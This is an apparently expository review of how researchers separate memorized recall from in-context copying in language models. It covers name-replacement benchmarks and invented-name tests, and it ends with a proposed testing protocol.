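The same study included a name cloze, in which GPT-4o correctly filled in 38.6% of the masked names in English, 19.7% in the published translations and 6.3% in the new ones. It can't have memorized the wording of the new translations, so it must have linked their content to a book it knew from another language. Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen in training.

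### Long documents with and without replacement

Long-context benchmarks often use novels, because few other texts are long enough. For *∞BENCH* (also called InfiniteBench), Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had annotators replace the main characters' names and other prominent entities with unrelated ones, creating what they call "fake novels". The questions, answers and reference summaries use the new names too. GPT-4 correctly answered 67% of the multiple-choice questions, which had four options each and came with nearly 200,000 tokens of text. The researchers tested models only on the altered novels, so we can't tell how much the replacement lowered the models' scores.

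Another task in the benchmark hides one occurrence of a character's name in a film or drama script. It resembles a name cloze, but the rest of the script still contains the names, so a model can copy the name, infer it from the conversation or recall the scene. Claude 2 scored 46.5% and GPT-4 scored 8.5%, and any of these abilities might explain the difference.

Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *LV-Eval*, compared scores with and without replacement. Annotators chose keywords and phrases in each question and answer, wrote substitutes, and used these throughout the text. They preferred words without synonyms, since a synonym left in the text could reveal the original or break a connection. The new statements could contradict common knowledge as long as the text was internally consistent.

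The researchers also asked the models the questions without giving them the text. On questions based on Wikipedia, Yi-6B scored 16.1 out of 100 before the replacements and 6.1 after, so the replacements removed most of what it could answer from memory or common knowledge. ChatGLM3-6B fell from 12.2 to 5.0.

When ChatGLM3 received a 16,000-word text with the question, replacing names lowered its score from 28.5 to 21.3. This 7.2-point drop is almost the same as the 7.3-point drop without the text, so lost recall could account for all of it, although the model may have used memory for different questions in the two cases. Yi's score fell by 10 points without the text and 7 with it.

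An even clearer comparison comes from a test in which the model has to find a single fact in a long book. LongChat-7B and ChatGLM3-6B both have windows of 32,000 tokens. When a text was too long, the researchers cut out its middle, which often removed the fact. LongChat took the test in English and ChatGLM3 in Chinese, with these scores:

| Text length (words or Chinese characters) | Share of texts in which the fact should survive | LongChat, original | LongChat, replaced | ChatGLM3, original | ChatGLM3, replaced |
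| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 100% | 65.5 | 42.3 | 63.2 | 91.8 |
| 32,000 | 100% | 71.4 | 29.8 | 68.3 | 78.0 |
| 64,000 | 50% | 64.0 | 11.1 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| 128,000 | 25% | 64.3 | 8.9 | 63.0 | 17.2 |
| 256,000 | 12.5% | 85.8 | 7.0 | 58.2 | 8.5 |

With the original wording, LongChat did best on the longest texts, even though seven out of eight of them no longer contained the fact, so it must have answered mostly from memory. After the replacement, both models' scores fell as the fact became less likely to remain in the text, as we would expect if they were now getting the answer from there. Each language had only one question, with the fact in 200 different positions, so these figures do not show how common the problem is.

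Replacement did not always lower scores. ChatGLM3 scored much higher after replacement on the shorter Chinese texts, and it is unclear why. On another set of Chinese questions, its score with 16,000 characters was 44.8 before replacement and 44.9 after. The annotators had already removed questions that common sense could answer from both this set and its English version. The model may therefore have relied little on recall for the Chinese questions, but the same filtering did not prevent the English score from falling from 41.5 to 33.5.

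Stronger models can answer more from memory. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model answered 41% correctly without the articles and 69% with them.

### New names for familiar characters

Detective stories are a natural test of whether a model can work out an answer from a long text. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked three versions of GPT-4 to identify the culprit in old mystery stories. The stories and discussions of them are widely available online, so the models had probably encountered many of the solutions. Gupta therefore made several versions of each story. One swapped the characters' names with each other, while the others replaced them with names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood.

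Accuracy was highest with the original names, fell noticeably when the characters swapped names, and rose again with the famous names. But in the abstract, Gupta writes that widely recognized names in particular lowered accuracy. Both statements could be true if accuracy with the famous names was between the other two results, but the abstract makes famous names sound like the hardest case.

Swapping names within a story may be harder for a model than replacing them with outside names, because the remembered culprit's name is still in the text. In the Sherlock Holmes story "A Case of Identity", the culprit is James Windibank. If he and Watson exchange names, the right answer is "Watson", but a model that recalls the solution may answer "Windibank", since a character in the story still has that name. If Windibank becomes Draco Malfoy instead, the remembered name no longer appears, which may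 lead the model to take its answer from the text.

Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, compared three ways of replacing character names in television shows, films and novels. Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* could become "P0", a name from the same culture such as "Andrew", or a Chinese name such as "Jie Zhang". They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 which work each excerpt came from. Chinese names reduced accuracy the most in all three models.

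The researchers think cultural distance weakens the association with the original character. Another possible explanation is that a placeholder only removes a clue, while a Chinese name also adds a misleading one by suggesting that the excerpt comes from a Chinese story.

They then renamed the main characters in six existing tests, with these scores before and after:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
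| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing who is speaking | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Finding mentions of the culprit in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarizing a television episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Linking mentions of the same character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Answering questions about *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
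| Judging a character's personality | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

The largest drop is also the hardest to interpret. To guess who is speaking, a model has to know what the characters are like, and a short excerpt with the speakers' names removed may not reveal that. A viewer would also use knowledge of the show. When Joey becomes "Cuixia", the model can no longer connect that knowledge to any of the possible answers. Jiang and Ferraro supplied short character descriptions to make up for this, but they made little difference. The drop therefore includes the loss of knowledge the task needs, as well as of memorized lines.

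Telling the models to reason from relationships and events rather than recall the answer had a comparatively small effect, lowering GPT-4o's score on this task from 78% to about 70%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently to both changes.

### What a drop in score can mean

A model may score lower after renaming because it can no longer use recall, or because renaming changed the text in other ways. Researchers often interpret the lower score as proof that the model had relied on memory.

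Replacing names can break the links between mentions of a character. If "Elizabeth" becomes "Margaret" but "Liz" stays the same, the text seems to have an extra character. Pronouns cause a similar problem. Jiang and Ferraro write that their Chinese names preserve gender, but their appendix labels the list they used for *Friends* as swapping it. Monica became "Bojing" and Joey became "Cuixia". When GPT-4 described the renamed characters, it called Bojing "he" and Cuixia "she". A model may then struggle to connect these names to pronouns in the script that still fit Monica and Joey.

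New names also have their own associations. A character called Hermione Granger may seem less likely to be the murderer than one called Draco Malfoy, even if the plot is the same.

Almost any change to a text can also make it harder to process. In *XL²Bench*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024) altered novels in several ways and tested the model InternLM2-Chat-20B. Replacing names, places and times lowered its score for chapter summaries from 17.2 to 5.1. Inserting an unrelated short story, without changing any names in the novel, lowered the original score to 5.2. For descriptions of characters, the score fell from 22.0 to 3.3 with replacement and to 2.5 with the inserted story.

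Ni and colleagues take these drops as evidence that their changes reduce the effect of memorized texts. But inserting a story left the novel's text intact, so the model could still have recognized the novel. The extra text may simply have confused the model, and so may the replacements. The two changes did differ in their effects on summaries of whole novels, where scores were 5.0 after replacement and 13.4 after insertion.

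Memory can also lower a score by supplying the wrong answer when a passage contradicts a known fact. Yuan and colleagues report that some models detected the altered facts and gave the real ones instead. When Fang, Sun and colleagues rewrote the evidence for answers in HotpotQA, random new answers lowered scores, but rewrites designed to contradict the model's memory lowered them further. The size of the drop therefore depends on the replacement as well as on how much the model had relied on memory.

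Two comparisons help separate these causes. Asking the questions without the text, as Yuan and colleagues did, shows how much a model can answer from memory and whether replacing the names prevents this. Making a harmless edit, such as substituting aliases as Longpre and colleagues did, shows how much editing alone hurts performance.

People can check whether the altered text still makes sense. Jiang and Ferraro had three people answer 100 questions with the original names and then with the new ones. According to the appendix, their accuracy changed by +0.9, −2.7 and −7.2 points, although the main text gives the largest change as 2.2. The person with the largest drop was the only one who knew the series, which is consistent with the new names making recall less useful. None of the three thought the new names made any question unsolvable. But they had all answered the same questions before,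 so practice could have hidden some of the difficulty the new names added.

A stronger design would apply the same replacement to texts that the model cannot have memorized, such as books published after its training. If $S$ is the average score, we can estimate the effect of lost recall as

$$\left(S^{\text{known}}_{\text{original}} - S^{\text{known}}_{\text{renamed}}\right) - \left(S^{\text{new}}_{\text{original}} - S^{\text{new}}_{\text{renamed}}\right)$$

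Suppose renaming lowers a model's score from 80 to 60 on famous novels and from 55 to 48 on new ones. The model has no memory of the new novels to lose, so their 7-point drop is an estimate of the damage from broken links, awkward text and misleading associations. The other 13 points of the 20-point drop on famous novels are probably due to lost recall. This assumes that renaming does that damage equally to both groups, so the novels should be similar in style, length and number of characters.

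Researchers can reduce the influence of any particular name by drawing new names at random for each trial and averaging the results, much as Hermann and colleagues reshuffled their markers. If the score varies a lot between sets of names, the choice of names is affecting the answers.

Wrong answers can also suggest why a model failed. In the altered "A Case of Identity", a model that accuses the character now called Windibank has probably recalled the original solution. If it wrongly accuses someone else, it may have lost track of who did what. This comparison is possible because Gupta swaps names within a story, which keeps the remembered name available as a wrong answer.

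## What the invented-name test cannot show, and how to strengthen it

The model of Al-Rfou and colleagues spelled out "zjakdmu bmijwxn" from a source 434 characters back, so it can copy a name over that distance. This result does not tell us how the model produces "elizabeth" in the unaltered passage, which is closer to what people want to know about a model that works with real documents. A model may also recognize a passage despite the edits, an invented name may have unintended associations, and a single example is little evidence of how often copying succeeds.

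### From an invented name to a real one

After the original seed, the model can get "elizabeth" either from the context or from its weights. Its success with the invented name rules out only the explanation that it had to recall "elizabeth" because it could not copy from so far back. It may still have recalled the name, or copying and recall may both have contributed.

Replacing a familiar name with an invented one may change whether the model relies on its context or its weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* describes a simple theoretical model with two predictors, one that uses the context and one that uses the weights, and a gate that combines them. The gate relies more on the weights for inputs with many training examples and more on the context for inputs with few. If language models work like this, replacing "elizabeth" with "zjakdmu bmijwxn" makes the model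 more likely to copy, so the test partly causes the copying it measures.

There is some evidence of this in real language models. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, asked Pythia models 122 kinds of question, such as what a place's official language is. For each kind, they used 50 real names and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and placed various statements before the question. They define the *susceptibility* of a name as the amount by which knowing the statement reduces uncertainty about the model's answer:

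$$\chi = H(A \mid q) - H(A \mid C, q)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $A$ is the answer, $C$ is the statement and $q$ is the question with the name filled in. If $\chi$ is zero, the statements make no difference.

In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question, and for 61 of 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, perhaps because it knew too little about the real names. The study measured answers about a name rather than the spelling of the name itself, but we still can't assume that a model treats "elizabeth" the same way as a name it has never encountered.

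It is also hard to generalize from a model's failure on an invented item. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) finds that early in training, language models become able to learn from context with arbitrary new tokens, then quickly lose this ability. A model may therefore fail on a token it has never seen but still use context well when the tokens are familiar. The 2018 test avoids this problem because its strange name consists of ordinary letters.

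Testing increasingly familiar names would narrow the gap between "zjakdmu" and "elizabeth". For example, "charlotte" has nine letters, like "elizabeth", so swapping them would not shift the rest of the text. A model can spell "charlotte" from memory, but nothing it learned in training should lead it to predict a Charlotte at the inquiry into Mary's letters. If the model predicts "charlotte" at the target only when the name occurs in the seed, then copying doesn't require a strange name. We would still have to infer that the model copies "elizabeth" too, but the inference would be more reasonable.

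### Changing what the model knows

Researchers could also change the training instead of the text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied memorization this way. They continued training a partly trained Pythia model twice on the same data, except that in one run they inserted new passages at regular intervals. The version trained without these passages shows what the model would have predicted if it had never seen them. It correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other version had apparently memorized, so those tokens did not require memorization.

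The same design would work for names. We could train one version of a model on many texts about a fictional queen and the other without them, then give both the same story about her. The name, the wording and the distance to the source would be identical, so only the model's knowledge would differ. If disabling the copying heads stopped only the version trained without those texts from predicting the name, then recall can take over when copying fails. To see whether the version trained on them normally copies the name anyway, we would have to measure how much the copying heads contribute when they are working.

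A model with a built-in copying component gives a more direct indication. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* combine the usual prediction with one from a head that points to earlier positions in the text:

$$P(v) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,P_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The model sets the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each token. The copying head's share of the probability of a name $v$ is $\lambda P_{\text{copy}}(v)/P(v)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the copying head gives the name a probability of 0.9, and the usual prediction gives it 0.5, then its total probability is 0.74 and the copying head supplies 73% of it.

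This share does not measure copying exactly. The rest of the network still has some induction heads, so the usual prediction may also include copying. Where the copying head points also depends on the network's final internal state, which may already represent a name the model has recalled. The head would then point to "elizabeth" in the text because the model had recalled that name.

### Recognizing a passage without its words

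Replacing a name doesn't erase a model's memory of the passage. This was not a problem for the 2018 model, which had not trained on the test portion of text8, but many current models have trained on all of Wikipedia.

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced nearly all content words, not just names, with nonsense. They kept function words and endings such as "-ed", so "A boy walked into a store" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". They then told GPT-5.1 to translate the texts into normal English.

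They used 150 passages, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They scored each translation by the similarity between vectors representing its meaning and the original's, with 1 being a perfect match. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 when they matched each translation with a random passage from the same genre, so the model had recovered something specific to each text. An excerpt from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, and its translation included the narrator's names, Philip and Pirrip.

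The average is hard to interpret. Lupyan and Yang note that in the middle of the scale, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details. The result for *Great Expectations* is clearer and looks like recall.

Recall can't explain all the successes, though. Lupyan and Yang also matched nine texts from sources the model had trained on, such as Wikipedia, with unpublished student essays on the same topics. The average similarity was 0.69 for the seen texts and 0.61 for the unseen ones. This difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real effect. One student essay scored 0.92, while the Wikipedia text on the same topic scored 0.54.

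Names help separate recall from inference in these translations. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a sports article published the same day. The model worked out from the numbers and sentence structure that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards. It could also infer that some nonsense words stood for football teams, but not which ones, and it turned the Steelers into the Giants and the Dolphins into the Eagles. Sentence structure could not have supplied "Pirrip" either, so the model almost certainly remembered that name.

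A model can also recall a name from its knowledge of the subject, even if the passage is new. When translating an unpublished student essay about a film, a model correctly rendered the surname of the character Chow Mo-wan as "Chow", presumably because it knew the film.

### Does this affect a plain prediction test?

Lupyan and Yang's results may not apply to a test like Al-Rfou and colleagues' 2018 one. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did well at the translations. Models trained to follow instructions but not to reason did badly, and base models, which have only learned to predict text, could not do the task at all. Al-Rfou and colleagues used a base model and gave it no instructions.

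Text8 has no capitals, digits or punctuation, which would make recognition harder still. When Lupyan and Yang converted the texts to lowercase and removed the numerals, or simplified the punctuation, the model no longer recovered the *Great Expectations* excerpt almost perfectly. Surprisingly, replacing every content word with "BLANK" did not lower the average score, so the model didn't need information about which nonsense words were repeated.

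But the 2018 test changed only three mentions of one name, and base models can still recall a memorized text after such a light edit. Huang and colleagues tested small GPT-Neo models after other researchers' methods had supposedly made them forget certain passages. With two of these methods, the models could still complete 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts, and 56% when the researchers tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt, such as replacing one word with a similar one. Some of the increase comes from making so many attempts. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that a memorized sequence remains partly memorized when rewritten with synonyms.

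Word order isn't essential for recognition either. When Srivastava and colleagues shuffled the words in published translations of novels, the models' accuracy at naming the book and author fell by only 7%.

A current base model would probably still recognize a famous passage with one name changed, but its memory of the passage can't supply the spelling of a new random name. That memory can help it predict that a mention of the English queen comes next, which might raise the probability of the first "z" if the model has connected the new name with her, or lower it if the model favors "elizabeth". The original passage doesn't contain the remaining letters, "jakdmu", so predicting them correctly after the "z" is good evidence of copying even in a famous text. For the first letter, and for any comparison with the real name, passages published after the model's training are safer.

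### Names that are not neutral

A very strange invented name can mislead because it may stand out and lead the model to copy more than it normally would. A name that looks like a real word can also mislead, because the model may be able to guess part of the spelling or may associate the name with something.

*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) shows how easily nonsense acquires associations, though in an image generator rather than a language model. Fraser generated 16 pictures from each of 350 nonsense strings. Each string's score was the share of its pictures whose closest match, among all pictures in the experiment, came from the same string. Scores averaged 0.37 for words built from suggestive English sounds, such as "cr-" in "crash", 0.21 for random pronounceable words and 0.14 for unpronounceable strings.

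Ten strings got a perfect score, and Fraser traced six of them to real words:

| String | Real word or name |
| --- | --- |
| gopis | milkmaids in Hindu tradition |
| coxen | Coxen's fig parrot, an Australian bird |
| skogum | "skog", Swedish for "forest" |
| drudgea | the Drudge Report, a news website |
| crashor | "crash" |
| groomus | "groom" |

The last four had passed a check against an English dictionary. Fraser investigated only the strings with perfect scores, so the rest may include more such cases. The classification is also generous, because Fraser counts "broomix" and "crashax" as free of real associations although they contain "broom" and "crash". Even the unpronounceable "wtxmtb" got a perfect score, for no clear reason.

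Language researchers have several ways to make better invented names. Lupyan and Yang took theirs from the ARC Nonword Database, a collection of made-up words for psychology experiments, and chose ones with few "neighbors", or real words that resemble them. At least half of their words had no neighbors, and no word had more than two.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, generate new words with a program that estimates from lists of real words how likely each letter is to follow each short sequence of letters. It then uses those probabilities to build a word one letter at a time. It keeps separate statistics for the beginning, middle and end of words, because English words can end in "ng" but don't start with it. A further step removes real English words, repeated letters and unpronounceable consonant clusters.

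The invented names include "Kitylu", "Deraw" and "Atool". Sadhu and colleagues write that such words have no prior meaning for any trained model. This claim is too strong, since "Atool" contains "tool", which is also one of the categories in their test. Checking each name for complete words in several languages would have caught this.

For models with public training data, we can search the data for the name. Du and colleagues searched the Pythia models' training data and removed the invented names they found there. With a commercial model, the best option is to generate names just before the test. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ strings of fourteen letters, so a random one is very unlikely to exist already, although shorter pieces of it will. "Zjakdmu bmijwxn" is no longer safe to use, because it has been online since 2018 and later models may have trained on it.

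One appearance in the training data might not matter much. Huang and colleagues trained models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a batch containing a new passage, then continued training on other text. With 128 sequences in a batch, the larger model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage. When the passage's tokens were shuffled, the models reproduced about 5. But a short name may have only 5 tokens, and a well-known example can appear in many copies of the same paper.

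### New tokens instead of new spellings

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, use a stricter method. They fill an unused place in the model's vocabulary with an artificial vector, which creates a token that cannot have occurred in training. To make the vector resemble those of ordinary tokens, they draw it at random from a distribution with the same mean and pattern of variation as real token vectors.

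They used these tokens to study how models choose between "a" and "an", but a copying test could use one as a character's name in a story. Nothing in the weights would link the name to any person or text. The models they studied use the same vectors for input and output tokens, so a model could also predict the new token at the target.

However, such a name would be a single token with no spelling to copy, like the numbered markers in the news stories. The method also requires access to the model's weights. *Dual Process Learning* suggests that a failure might only mean that the model handles new tokens badly.

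Researchers who use sequences of existing tokens have to avoid the opposite problem, which is that some tokens in a vocabulary hardly ever occur in training. Feucht and colleagues therefore made their nonsense by shuffling the tokens of real documents instead of drawing from the vocabulary list, so that common tokens were also common in the nonsense.

### A stronger protocol

If a model copies a name correctly in a single attempt, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 5%. If it copied 95 of 100 names, the 95% interval would run from about 89% to 98%.

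The following protocol is a proposal that combines methods from several of these studies:

1. **Choose 100 or more passages.** Half should come from texts that the model has probably seen, and half from texts published after its training. Each should mention a person by name several times, and the last mention is the target.
2. **Make matched names.** Generate a pronounceable name for each passage, and shuffle its letters to get a random one, so that "kitylu" might become "ytklui". Both then have the same length and the same letters. For a model with longer tokens, keep only pairs that split into the same number of tokens. Add an unrelated real name, like "charlotte", and check all the invented names as described above.
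3. **Vary the distance.** Keep the name at only one earlier mention and use pronouns for the others. Choosing a different mention changes the distance. The total length of the context should stay the same, because extra text can make copying harder even at a fixed distance.
4. **Remove the source without adding a rival.** In the edited 2018 seed, "the other queen" could take the place of the invented name. It has fifteen characters, like "zjakdmu bmijwxn", and fits the sentence, since Mary was a queen too.
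5. **Score the real and invented names after both the original and the edited context.** This gives the four combinations needed to calculate the copying gain for each name. Scoring both names after the version with "the other queen" as well shows how predictable each is when neither is available to copy.
6. **Add a decoy.** In a separate condition, give another person in the passage an invented name with the same first letter. The model then has to choose between two possible continuations after that letter. Swap the two names in half the trials, so that neither is easier on average.
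7. **Disable copying heads.** Disable the heads that copy random tokens, as Feucht and colleagues did, and repeat the test. As a control, disable the same number of other heads. It is worth trying several numbers, because disabling too many heads can stop a model from copying altogether.

The decoy makes the task considerably harder. With only one invented name in the text, a model can find the right letters by matching the ones it has just received. With two names that start alike, it has to use the story to work out which person comes next. The difference in log probability between the two continuations measures how well it does this:

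$$d = \log_2 P(\text{rest of the correct name} \mid \text{first letter}) - \log_2 P(\text{rest of the decoy} \mid \text{first letter})$$

A value of 3 bits means the model assigns the correct name eight times the probability it assigns the decoy. Human readers should first confirm that the passage makes clear whom the target refers to, because a value near zero would be reasonable if the passage were ambiguous.

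Researchers should treat each passage as one observation, report how much the results vary between passages, and repeat the test with newly generated names. Sadhu and colleagues similarly used 20 random seeds to generate 20 sets of 30 conversations for their reasoning test. They found no significant differences between the sets for eight models on two tasks. A copying test may be more sensitive to the choice of names because the model has to spell them.

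### What the possible results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The model predicts both kinds of invented name when the source is there, and neither when it is missing | It can copy arbitrary names, and neither strangeness nor familiar spelling is necessary |
| It copies random names better than pronounceable ones | Strange strings stand out, or ordinary words compete with the pronounceable names |
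| It copies pronounceable names better than random ones | It partly relies on normal spelling patterns |
| It predicts an invented name without the source | The name was in the training data, resembles a real word or is still somewhere in the context |
| It copies well from nearby but not from far away | It has learned to copy, but only over a limited distance |
| It often continues with the decoy | It can copy letters but doesn't reliably identify the right person |
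| It predicts the real name equally well with and without the source | It can recall or infer the name, and may or may not copy it when the source is there |
| It predicts the real name much better with the source | It uses the earlier mention, probably by copying |
| Disabling copying heads hurts invented names but not real ones | Real names have another route, such as concept heads or recall |
| Disabling copying heads hurts both, and disabling other heads hurts neither | The same heads help the model to produce real names |
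| Disabling copying heads hurts neither | The search missed the important heads, or others took over |

The probability of a random name usually has more room to rise than that of a pronounceable one, so their copying gains are not directly comparable. To find out whether strangeness helps, we should compare the two names' probabilities when the source is present, leaving out the first letter. Equal probabilities near 1 would mean that the model copies both well, whatever their gains.

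If the model predicts the real name equally well with and without the source, it may still have copied the name when the source was there, so we have to examine its internals. We could measure how much the copying heads raise the logit of "elizabeth" in the normal run, or change the name they receive from the source, as Dahiya and Blondin did in small Pythia models. If the prediction then shifts toward the substituted name, the heads were helping to copy "elizabeth" even though the model could have produced it without them. Disabling the heads would not settle the question if the model can then recall the name instead.

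Disabling heads can also hurt a prediction for reasons unrelated to copying, especially if the model has few heads. Scoring ordinary words that have not appeared earlier in the passage is a good check. If these also become harder to predict, the damage is too general to show how the model produces names. Real and invented names should also have similar numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues found that the division between their two kinds of copying head was weaker for single-token words, so if "elizabeth" is one token and an invented name is five, a difference between their results might be due more to length than to familiarity.
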